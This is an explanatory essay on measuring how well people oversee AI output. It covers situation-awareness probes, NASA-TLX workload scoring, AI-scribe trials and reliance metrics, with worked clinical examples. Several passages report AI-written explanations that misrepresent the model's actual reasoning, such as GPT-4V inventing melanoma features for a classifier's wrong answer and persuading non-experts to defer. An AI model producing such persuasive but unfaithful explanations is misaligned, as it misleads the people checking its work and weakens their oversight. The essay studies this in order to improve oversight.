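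Good situation awareness also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association with task performance. Salmon and colleagues point out that an expert may perform acceptably with a poor picture of the situation, and that a novice may have an excellent picture but not know what to do. A study therefore has to measure decisions as well as situation awareness.

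### Asking without stopping, and asking for ratings

When researchers cannot freeze the task, they can ask questions while the work goes on. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), designed for air traffic controllers, the researcher telephones the controller and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to give a correct answer indicates situation awareness, and the time taken to pick up the phone indicates workload. On a ward, a colleague could ring and ask whether the patient has had surgery recently.

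SPAM's questions may improve the awareness they are meant to measure. A physician who is asked "Is either leg swollen?" will go and look. She can also delay answering until she has a quiet moment, which makes her awareness look better than it was. In Endsley's meta-analysis, SPAM detected the expected difference in 64% of studies, a much lower rate than SAGAT's.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper, because people simply rate themselves after the task. The full version has ten ratings from 1 to 7, including how complex the situation was, how good the information was and how much mental capacity they had to spare. A short version has three: their understanding, the demand on their attention, and the supply of attention they had available. Researchers usually combine them like this:

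SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose the physician reads a smooth summary and rates her understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 5. Her SART score is 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. Without the summary, she has to search the notes herself, and she rates her understanding 4, demand 5 and supply 5, for a score of 4. The scores imply that she is far better informed with the summary, even if she found the swollen calf only when she searched the notes.

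Most studies that compared SART with probes have found no significant correlation between them. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. If so, SART is especially unsuitable for judging a language model's output, since fluent text can raise confidence and make reading easier without giving the reader any new information.

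### Feeling informed

People overrate their understanding even of familiar objects. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the way things such as zips, locks and flush toilets work. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of them worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it was much stronger for how things work than for plain facts or for procedures such as recipes.

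This makes it hard to evaluate explanations by asking readers about them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish how well people feel they understand a system (*explanation satisfaction*) from how they actually think it works (their *mental model*). A questionnaire can measure satisfaction, but to test people's mental models, an evaluator has to give them a task that uses those models, such as explaining the system or predicting its behavior.

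Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is easy to adapt. The physician rates how well she understands why the patient is breathless, explains it in writing, and then rates her understanding again. A fall from 6 to 4 would suggest that the summary had made her feel better informed than she was. A steady rating wouldn't prove that her explanation was right, so someone still has to check it.

### Predicting what the model will do

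If a person understands why a model gives its answers, she should be able to predict them. In a *forward simulation* test, she sees a new case and predicts the model's output. In a *counterfactual simulation* test, she sees a case with the model's answer, then predicts whether a given change to the case would change the answer. For example, she might see that the model's diagnosis was pneumonia for a patient with a fever, a cough and a swollen calf, then predict its diagnosis for the same patient without the fever.

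To find out whether explanations help, researchers compare people who saw them with people who saw only the model's answers:

benefit of explanations = correct predictions with explanations (%) − correct predictions without them (%)

If people predict 30 of 40 answers correctly with explanations and 24 without, the benefit is 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points.

A person can do well on such a test without understanding the model. If the model is right about 80% of patients, a good physician can ignore everything she has read about it, predict the correct diagnosis each time, and score close to 80%. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal balanced the cases the model got right and wrong in a 2020 experiment. They also removed the explanations before people made their forward predictions, so that the explanations could not reveal the answers. Most of the explanation methods they tested did not clearly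 help, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones were useful.

Explanations written by a language model can make people worse at predicting its answers, because they may imply things about the model that aren't true. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to say that penguins can fly, but it may well not. The paper found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions like this, and that more plausible explanations were no better. Both models are old now, but the test works just as well on new ones.

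Chatbots' answers are partly random, which limits how accurately anyone can predict them. If a model suggests pneumonia in seven out of ten runs, nobody can predict a single run with more than 70% accuracy on average. Researchers should run each case several times and ask participants to predict the most common answer.

A similar test measures whether the physician knows the model's limits. She sees pairs of cases, such as a textbook pneumonia and a lung clot with a fever, and says which one the model is more likely to get wrong. The researchers then check her choices against the model's error rates. Knowing where the model is likely to fail is arguably more useful to her than knowing its reasons, because it tells her which cases to check more carefully. But a physician could learn to predict a bad model perfectly, and neither kind of prediction shows that she understands the patient.

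### Quizzes and teach-back

A short-answer quiz is the simplest test of whether someone has understood a document. Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links* to evaluate a tool for reading scientific papers. The tool lets readers click on part of a figure to see an AI-written description of it and links to the passages that discuss it. Readers with the tool scored significantly higher on the quiz than a group who read the same paper without it, and there was no evidence that they took longer or found the work more taxing.

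The tool kept the original paper on the screen, so readers could compare the AI's descriptions with it. They could not have done this with a summary that replaced the paper. The quiz measured how well people understood what the paper said, but an overseer also has to notice when a document is wrong.

Teach-back is a more demanding test. Clinicians already use it when they ask patients to explain in their own words what they are supposed to do at home. To test the physician, a researcher could ask her to hand the patient over to a colleague who has not seen the record. Someone who doesn't know whether she had the model's summary would then score the handover against a checklist, perhaps with one point for mentioning the calf and another for explaining why it matters.

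When a clinician hands over a patient after reading a model's summary of the case, she has to decide for herself what is important, whereas a quiz question can give her a hint. But she may just repeat the model's phrases. A follow-up question that the summary doesn't answer, such as what would change her mind about a diagnosis of pneumonia, should help show whether she has thought about the case.

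### Who benefits from an explanation?

The largest recent experiment on explanations offers an indirect test of understanding, though it used none of these tests. If an explanation helps people understand a case, it should help them notice when the model is wrong about it.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; revised version published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to classify 12 photographs each as melanoma (a skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. An AI system also classified each photograph and was right for 10 of the 12. Some people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

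Accuracy rose from 69.7% unaided to 75.8% with the AI's help. The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions:

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
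| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations' lead in the last column depends on how often the AI was right. Their overall effect is roughly 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 = 7.7 points. If the AI had been right only half the time and nothing else had changed, their effect would have been 0.5 × 13.4 − 0.5 × 21.1, or about −4 points, slightly worse than the −3 points for the answer alone.

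So people seem to have followed the AI more closely without getting better at judging its answers. The explanations could hardly have shown them why the AI reached its answer, because an image classifier made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's features as signs of melanoma, for example that its two halves did not match. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

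Xu and colleagues got a different result from 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. It raised the accuracy of the physicians' first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong advice made almost no difference. Accuracy rose less with written explanations than with the bare answer (17.7 points against 25.8), but this difference was not significant. The physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had explanations (0.494) than when they had no AI (0.084).

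In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI at his own university, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. That makes sense, and it fits the finding that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task.

But the physicians' resistance to bad advice is less impressive than it sounds, because without the AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong, bad advice could have changed at most 11 or 12 correct answers per 100 cases to wrong ones. Xu and colleagues also classed people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. That is reasonable when there are only two possible answers, but a physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses and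 entered different wrong ones would also be classed as deferential, even though she had not deferred.

Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 points higher when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. This figure has the same weakness, but it is a reason to have people answer before they see the AI's answer, as in the two-step protocol.

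Other explanations may suit experts better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw explanations with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. The gain did not correlate with experience. Explanations can therefore help experts, and a study of primary care physicians doesn't show how specialists would use them. In a related experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, but that alone would not show that they understood more.

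### Taking the model away

A physician may answer every question correctly while the summary is fresh in her mind and be no better with the next patient who has a clot. To test whether understanding lasts, researchers have to take the model away and give people new cases, ideally some weeks later. They also need a comparison group that never had the model:

lasting effect = later unaided score of the model group − later unaided score of the comparison group

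If the physicians who used the model later score 68% without it, and the others score 72%, the lasting effect is −4 percentage points, no matter how well the first group did with the model's help.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when nobody had a chatbot. They didn't think they had learned less. Another group had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. These students did much better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

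Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among 52 software developers writing code with a library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, which developers have to do when they review an agent's code. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write everything, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

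Both experiments assigned people at random, so they are fairly convincing evidence of short-term effects. But the participants were learning something new and took the tests soon after the work, so the results don't show whether an experienced physician would lose a skill she already has.

The best-known evidence on that question concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors before and after they began to use AI routinely. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In a separate randomized trial in the same review, using AI during the examination raised the share from 40.4% to 54.8%. A tool could therefore help doctors find more adenomas while they use it and still leave them finding fewer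 without it.

This is only one study, and it had no comparison group, so different patients or busier doctors in the later period could explain the result. The review concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The AI also marked suspicious areas on a video image, which is quite different from a language model writing several paragraphs about a diagnosis. A better study would randomly assign some clinicians to start using a model six months before the others, then test everyone without it just before the second group starts.

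## How is cognitive burden measured, and when is a lower burden a bad sign?

A physician may read a model's output, understand her patient well, and still be worn out by the reading. If the output takes her ten hard minutes per patient, she will probably stop reading it properly before the end of a night shift. Researchers therefore measure effort as well as understanding, usually by asking readers how hard the reading was.

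### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies of AI tools and clinicians' workload or burnout, and 16 of them used NASA-TLX or something derived from it. After finishing a task, the person gives six ratings from 0 to 100. Here are some invented ratings from a physician who has just checked a model's diagnosis:

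| Scale | What she rates | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, searching and deciding the task took | 70 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed she felt | 60 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 40 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 65 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 30 |

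The performance scale is reversed, so a *low* rating means the overseer thinks she did well. People who fill in the form quickly sometimes miss this.

The original version has a second step, which weights the six scales by how much they mattered to her. She compares every pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15.

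weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Suppose her weights, in the order of the table, are 5, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 1:

(70 × 5 + 10 × 0 + 60 × 3 + 40 × 3 + 65 × 3 + 30 × 1) ÷ 15 = 875 ÷ 15 = 58.3

Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, known as the raw score:

(70 + 10 + 60 + 40 + 65 + 30) ÷ 6 = 275 ÷ 6 = 45.8

The raw score is lower mainly because it gives her physical demand rating of 10 as much weight as her mental demand rating of 70. Both scores are legitimate, but they differ by 12.5 points for the same person doing the same task. If one hospital reports weighted scores and another reports raw ones, the difference between their scores may come entirely from the scoring method.

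It isn't clear that the weights are worth the trouble. In 2006 Hart reviewed 29 studies comparing the two versions and found that the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes about the same. The choices between pairs can also be inconsistent. Our physician gave three scales a weight of 3, which is possible only if she chose in a circle (for example, time pressure over performance, performance over effort, and effort over time pressure).

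### What is wrong with the score?

Shortened versions cause more confusion than the weights do. One common version, the physician task load score, keeps four of the ratings (mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort) and adds them up, for a total between 0 and 400. Other researchers use only three. The same six ratings can therefore give four quite different results:

| Version | Score | Out of 100 |
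|---|---|---|
| Weighted NASA-TLX | 58.3 out of 100 | 58.3 |
| Raw NASA-TLX | 45.8 out of 100 | 45.8 |
| Physician task load (four ratings) | 205 out of 400 | 51.3 |
| Mental demand, temporal demand and effort only | 65 out of 100 | 65.0 |

Gong and colleagues point out that researchers often use shortened versions of NASA-TLX without validating them separately. Their review includes scores of 43, 221 and 461, all reported as NASA-TLX, and a score of 1.86 from a modified version with a seven-point scale.

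They also want future studies to report the six scales separately, because a total can hide changes that cancel each other out. If a model's draft lowered the physician's time pressure from 60 to 40 but raised her frustration from 30 to 50, her raw score would stay at 45.8.

People also rate from memory and by their own standards. One physician may give a 40 where another would give a 60, so comparisons work best when the same people try both conditions or are randomly assigned to one. The scale has no agreed point at which workload becomes dangerous. Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 20 to 40 means as much as the step from 60 to 80, which nobody has shown.

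The performance scale is a particular worry for oversight because false confidence can lower the measured workload. Suppose a fluent but wrong explanation leaves the physician sure that she has done well, and her performance rating goes from 40 to 10. Her raw score falls by 5 points and her weighted score by 6, although she worked as hard as before. The four-item score avoids this problem because it leaves performance out.

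### Measuring effort without asking

Other methods don't depend on a person's memory. In a secondary-task test, the person does a second, simple job while working, such as pressing a pedal whenever a small device on her collar buzzes. If she normally reacts in 350 milliseconds but takes 520 while checking a diagnosis, the extra 170 suggests that checking leaves her little attention to spare. Researchers use much the same idea when they telephone air traffic controllers and time how long the controllers take to pick up.

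| Measure | What it picks up | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary task | How much attention she has to spare | She may neglect one task to do well on the other |
| Time and interaction logs | How long she took, and what she opened or edited | Interruptions, or a page that is open but unread |
| Pupil size | Effort from moment to moment, since pupils widen when people think hard | The brightness of the room and the screen |
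| Heart-rate variability | Strain over several minutes, since the gaps between beats become more even | Movement, breathing and caffeine |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Changes in the brain's electrical rhythms from second to second | Blinks, muscle movements and a badly fitting cap |

Logs are the easiest of these measures to collect, and the only ones that record what a person did. A 400-word note takes about 96 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so a physician who signs it after 20 seconds hasn't read it, even if she says on a questionnaire that she did. A long time is harder to interpret, because she may have been thinking or may have been interrupted.

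The physiological signals are useful because they can follow a task through its stages, whereas a questionnaire gives one answer at the end. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Questions the Right Way*, used EEG to study only four people as they wrote prompts. Each participant had a different complex task, such as planning a 30-day trip or specifying a mobile app. On the first day, they prompted a commercial chatbot by themselves. On the second, they did the same task with PAWNI, a system that asked them questions and then wrote a detailed prompt for them.

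The participants wore a 32-channel EEG cap, and an assistant marked the recording whenever they moved from one stage to the next. Sankar and colleagues then calculated:

load index = strength of theta waves at the front of the head ÷ strength of alpha waves further back

Theta waves at the front of the brain tend to get stronger when people work hard mentally, and alpha waves further back tend to get weaker, so a higher ratio of theta to alpha suggests more effort. With PAWNI, this index was 29% lower while people waited for a response, 20% lower while they composed their messages and 19% lower while they read the output. It was only 7% lower while they checked the output against their list of requirements.

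An overseer would care most about that last figure. It suggests that help with writing the prompt leaves the checking about as hard as before, which is what Sankar and colleagues expected. But it comes from four people who all worked unaided first, so they already knew the task by the second day. With four pairs of results, even a perfectly consistent difference can't reach statistical significance.

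The EEG and the questionnaire also gave different results. Raw NASA-TLX scores fell from 39.6 to 21.7 with PAWNI, and all four people reported less workload. The EEG index fell by only 14% on average, and for one participant it rose by 38%. People with larger drops on the EEG tended to report smaller drops on the questionnaire, but with four people this correlation (−0.82) could easily be chance. Sankar and colleagues suggest that EEG measures effort from moment to moment, while the questionnaire reflects an overall impression, including how productive people felt.

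In the unaided session, participants rated physical demand (57.5) higher than mental demand (47.5), which is strange for an hour or so of typing. The physical rating may reflect the discomfort of wearing the cap.

### Effort that belongs to the task and effort that doesn't

None of these measures shows whether the effort was worth making. Cognitive load theory helps with that by distinguishing two kinds of effort. The psychologist John Sweller began developing the theory in the 1980s to explain why some lessons are harder to learn from than others. It starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. That limited capacity is shared between *intrinsic load*, the effort the material itself requires, and *extraneous load*, the effort caused by how it is presented.

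For the patient with the fever, the cough and the swollen calf, working out whether pneumonia or a lung clot fits the findings better is intrinsic load. It would be lower for a lung specialist, who has seen the combination many times and can treat it as one familiar pattern, but no design can remove it. Searching four screens of nursing notes for the swollen calf is extraneous load. A good summary would make that search unnecessary by mentioning the calf next to the breathlessness.

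Gong and colleagues argue that the effort of checking a summary is separate from extraneous load, which is the effort caused by a poor interface. Better design can remove extraneous load, but the burden of verification comes with supervising an AI system. In practice, the two mix. A physician has to confirm that the patient had knee surgery, but if the summary doesn't link to the surgical note, part of the time she spends finding it is due to poor design.

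A NASA-TLX rating can't separate the effort of weighing evidence from the effort of looking for it. A physician might rate mental demand at 70 in either case. Researchers can test for the difference by changing only how the content is presented, as Kuo and colleagues did when they put needless obstacles into ordinary tasks. If a better layout of the same findings lowers the physician's workload, the old layout was causing some of it.

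### Clearer output, or less checking?

Even that experiment can't show why the better layout lowered her workload. The findings may have been easier to compare, or the page may have looked so tidy that she stopped comparing them. Better instruments don't solve this, because her pupils would narrow, her reactions to the buzzer would speed up and her EEG would settle down in either case.

The remedy is to report workload together with the errors she catches. Suppose a hospital tests three layouts for its diagnostic summaries, with 20 planted errors in each:

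| Layout | Raw NASA-TLX | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 55 | 14 of 20 |
| New layout A | 45 | 15 of 20 |
| New layout B | 32 | 8 of 20 |

If the hospital judged by workload alone, it would choose layout B and miss twice as many errors as it does now (12 instead of 6). Layout A saves less effort, but the effort it saves seems to be the kind that doesn't help catch errors. The hospital also needs to count false alarms, since anyone can catch all 20 errors by rejecting everything.

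It may seem neater to combine the two results into one. In 1993 Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer proposed a formula for doing this in research on teaching:

efficiency = (standardized performance − standardized effort) ÷ √2

"Standardized" means the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all the conditions. Suppose one layout takes average effort and people using it catch errors at a rate 0.5 standard deviations above average. Its efficiency is (0.5 − 0) ÷ 1.41 = 0.35. Another layout takes 1 standard deviation less effort than average, and people using it catch errors at a rate 0.5 standard deviations below average. Its efficiency is also 0.35, from (−0.5 + 1) ÷ 1.41. Treating the two layouts as equal may be reasonable in a classroom, since a pupil who learns slightly less but isn't exhausted can try again tomorrow. It isn't reasonable for an overseer, because her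 saved effort doesn't make up for the missed clot. It is safer to report effort and the error-catching rate side by side.

Less checking isn't always a bad sign, though. A physician who knows where the model tends to fail will spend less effort than a newcomer who reads every line with equal care, and she may catch just as many errors. A colleague who has given up checking also spends less effort, but catches fewer errors.

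### A time budget for checking

The same trade-off appears in the time a tool saves. Suppose a task takes a physician 10 minutes by hand. With a model's draft, she spends 2 minutes reading and 5 minutes checking, and 1 time in 10 she finds a fault that takes 10 minutes to repair.

average time with the model = reading + checking + (chance of a repair × repair time)

2 + 5 + (0.10 × 10) = 8 minutes

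The draft saves her 2 minutes per task, or 20%. A demonstration that counted only the 2 minutes of reading would have suggested an 80% saving. The saving also depends on how often the model makes faults. If 30% of drafts had faults, her average would be 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 minutes, and she would save no time.

Now suppose she gets tired and cuts the check to 1 minute. If she still found every fault, the average would be 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 minutes. But a 1-minute check will miss things. If she now finds only 3 of the 10 faults in every 100 drafts, she has fewer repairs to do, and the average falls further:

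2 + 1 + (0.03 × 10) = 3.3 minutes

So every fault she misses makes the tool look faster, because she doesn't spend 10 minutes fixing it.

| Per 100 tasks | Minutes spent | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,000 | Her own, which nobody has counted |
| Model, 5-minute check | 800 | 0 |
| Model, 1-minute check | 330 | 7 |

(The middle row assumes that a 5-minute check finds everything, which is generous.)

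The short check saves 470 minutes and lets through 7 more faults, or one for every 67 minutes saved. That may be a good trade if the typical fault is a misspelled street name, but it's a terrible one if the fault is a missed lung clot. A hospital that records only minutes can't tell whether the time saved justifies the extra faults.

### Physicians who stopped typing

The best evidence on workload comes from studies of ambient scribes, systems that record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft, so she is overseeing the system's output.

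*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 physicians from 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used a rival product called Nabla, or worked as usual. The main outcome, time spent writing notes, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care and hardly changed with DAX (−1.7%, 95% confidence interval −9.4 to 5.9).

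The physicians also reported physician task load scores, which range from 0 to 400. Compared with usual care, these fell by 39.9 points with DAX (95% confidence interval −71.9 to −7.9) and by 31.7 with Nabla (−63.8 to 0.4). The interval for Nabla just includes zero, so the evidence for it is weaker, although these figures don't show a clear difference between the two products. DAX users reported a lighter load without clearly saving time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, even when it takes as long.

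On a scale from 0 to 100, the two reductions are about 10 and 8 points. Gong and colleagues treat 10 points on NASA-TLX as the smallest difference that matters, and they put the reduction from ambient scribes at 24 to 40 points. The top of that range seems to be the UCLA figure of 39.9, which is on a 400-point scale. After conversion, the UCLA reductions are close to the 10-point threshold. They are also averages for physicians who used the scribes in only about 3 visits out of 10, so regular users may have gained more.

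The trial asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was "occasionally" (2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale). This suggests that at least some of them were checking the drafts, because a physician who signed every draft unread would have answered "never" and also reported a light workload. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that the trial was short and took place at a single academic center, and that effects on the quality of care still need study.

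The second randomized trial ran for 24 weeks in Wisconsin. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann gave 66 practitioners an AI scribe called Abridge. They randomly assigned each person to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. This stepped-wedge design suits a hospital that wants everyone to have the tool in the end.

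The main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfillment, with task load as a secondary one. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a 1-to-5 scale and documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day. Fulfillment rose by only 0.14 points, with a p-value of 0.04. That would usually count as significant, but Afshar and Baumann had set a stricter limit of 0.025 because they had two main outcomes. The reduction in work outside normal hours was also no longer significant once they removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

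Afshar and Baumann also report quality scores for 7,966 notes, apparently with a language model as the judge. The notes scored 4.99 for comprehensibility and 4.44 for accuracy, seemingly out of 5. Both scores are good, but when text is almost perfectly readable and somewhat less accurate, an overseer has little reason to slow down at the places where she should.

Before-and-after studies report bigger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before they got an AI scribe and again after 30 days. Task load from writing notes fell by 2.64 points on a 10-point scale, and the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

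| Study | Comparison group | Fall in task load | As a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, DAX | Yes, randomized | 39.9 of 400 | 10% |
| UCLA, Nabla | Yes, randomized | 31.7 of 400 | 8% |
| Six health systems | None | 2.64 of 10 | About 26% |

The six-system study had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers. Of the 451 who enrolled, only 272 completed both surveys, and people who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to fill in the second one. Its questions also differed because they asked specifically about notes. Even so, I expect some of the gap between 26% and 10% to come from the study's design, and a hospital should plan on 10%.

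The effect of an AI scribe on a doctor's workload also depends on what it replaces. It can reduce work for doctors who used to type their own notes but add work for those who had a human scribe. In a pilot in one emergency department, described in the same emergency-medicine review, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

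Gong and colleagues rate the evidence that AI scribes reduce workload as moderately certain, but none of the 21 studies they reviewed used a validated tool to measure the effort of checking or the tendency to over-trust. They conclude that nobody can yet say whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to checking.

### Engineers who found checking harder

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company about a year after it began introducing AI tools. Seven of the ten software engineers and one of the three architects described a heavier mental load, but none of the testers or senior managers did.

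The engineers explained that they were still responsible for code they hadn't written. One said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". Another said the work would go much faster if they didn't have to answer for the result. A third said AI "eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong".

Another cause was pressure to produce more. The engineer who read line by line also said he felt he had to do more because he now could. Yet he said that AI reduced his workload by summarizing large files. A single NASA-TLX score at the end of his week would have combined the help with reading, the burden of checking and the pressure to produce more.

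The interviewees were volunteers at one company that builds software for heavily regulated fields such as public health and taxation, where people may check more carefully than elsewhere. Alami and colleagues counted how many people mentioned a heavier load but did not measure how heavy it was. The interviews therefore can't show that AI raises engineers' workload in general, but they show where extra work can come from.

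Gong and colleagues distinguish tools that draft text, which tended to lower workload, from tools that raise alerts or mark images, which had mixed effects. For example, an AI system that warned of sepsis in a children's emergency department raised NASA-TLX scores from 43 to 57. This distinction does not fully explain why physicians felt relieved and engineers felt tired, because the engineers' coding tools also produce drafts.

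A better explanation may be how much the overseer already knows. A physician who heard the patient describe the cough can compare the draft with her own memory. An engineer who receives a thousand lines of new code has no such memory and must work out what the code does before he can judge it. A sepsis alert also gives a doctor new information that she has to investigate. The explanation doesn't fit every result, since decision support lowered workload in a simulation of massive blood transfusions (57.1, compared with 64.5 on paper). No study has tested the explanation directly.

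If it is right, the scribe results are a poor guide to tools that suggest diagnoses. A physician who reads "pneumonia" doesn't already remember the answer, so she has to go back to the patient to check it. If her workload fell as much as it does with a scribe, the first thing to check would be how often she had missed signs such as a swollen calf.

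## How can one tell well-placed reliance from blind acceptance?

A log of how often a physician accepts the model's diagnoses would not show those missed signs. Researchers often report two such figures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of her final answers that match the model's. The *switch fraction* is the share of her initial disagreements with the model after which she adopts its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that neither figure measures whether the advice was right. If she switches in 18 of 35 disagreements, she may have corrected 18 of her own mistakes or dropped 18 correct diagnoses.

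### Answer first, then look

To tell well-placed reliance from blind acceptance, researchers need to know what a physician thought before she saw the model's advice. The two-step protocol therefore records her answer before and after the advice. It comes from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" decides, hears from an "advisor" and decides again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its measures of reliance on this protocol. It compares the physician's first answer, the advice and her final answer with the truth. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them, she and the model agree from the start (on a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers must be the same). The measures exclude these four because nobody can tell whether she was relying on the model or on herself.

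That leaves the disagreements. If she was wrong and the model was right, switching is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping her answer is under-reliance. If she was right and the model was wrong, keeping her answer is correct self-reliance, and switching is over-reliance. Two scores summarize how she does:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times she switched to correct advice ÷ times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

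relative self-reliance (RSR) = times she kept her correct answer ÷ times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose she has to say whether each of 100 patients has a lung clot:

| Her first answer | The model's answer | Cases | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 15 |
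| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7 |

RAIR = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60

RSR = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70

Her accuracy rises from 70% (60 + 10) to 82% (60 + 15 + 7). The model alone is right in 85% of cases (60 + 25).

She switched 18 times in 35 disagreements, and 83 of her final answers match the model's. Suppose a colleague with the same first answers switches in only 8 of the 25 cases where the model is right, but in all 10 where it is wrong. His agreement and switch fractions are the same as hers, but his RAIR is 0.32, his RSR is 0, and his accuracy falls to 68%, so he would have done better without the model.

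A third physician who accepts every answer the model gives has an RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and an accuracy of 85%. He is more accurate than the first physician, though he catches none of the model's 15 mistakes and she catches 7. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together perform better than either alone (synergy), so she would fail their test too. To pass while still keeping 7 of her 10 correct answers, she would have to switch to the model's answer in at least 19 of the 25 cases where she was wrong.

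Synergy is a poor test of oversight if the 7 mistakes she caught were serious ones. It helps more to look at the two switching rates side by side. She switches 60% of the time when the advice is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so she can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. Somebody who was guessing would switch about equally often in both cases. (Sensitivity, or d′, measures the same ability in a way that also works when people don't answer first.)

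For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the physician first works out a dose of 60 mg, then sees the model's suggestion of 80 mg and settles on 65 mg, the weight is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she kept her first dose, and 1 means she adopted the model's. Like the switch fraction, the weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so researchers should average it separately for good and bad advice. It is undefined when the advice matches her first answer, because the formula would divide by zero.

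### Did people who saw explanations choose better?

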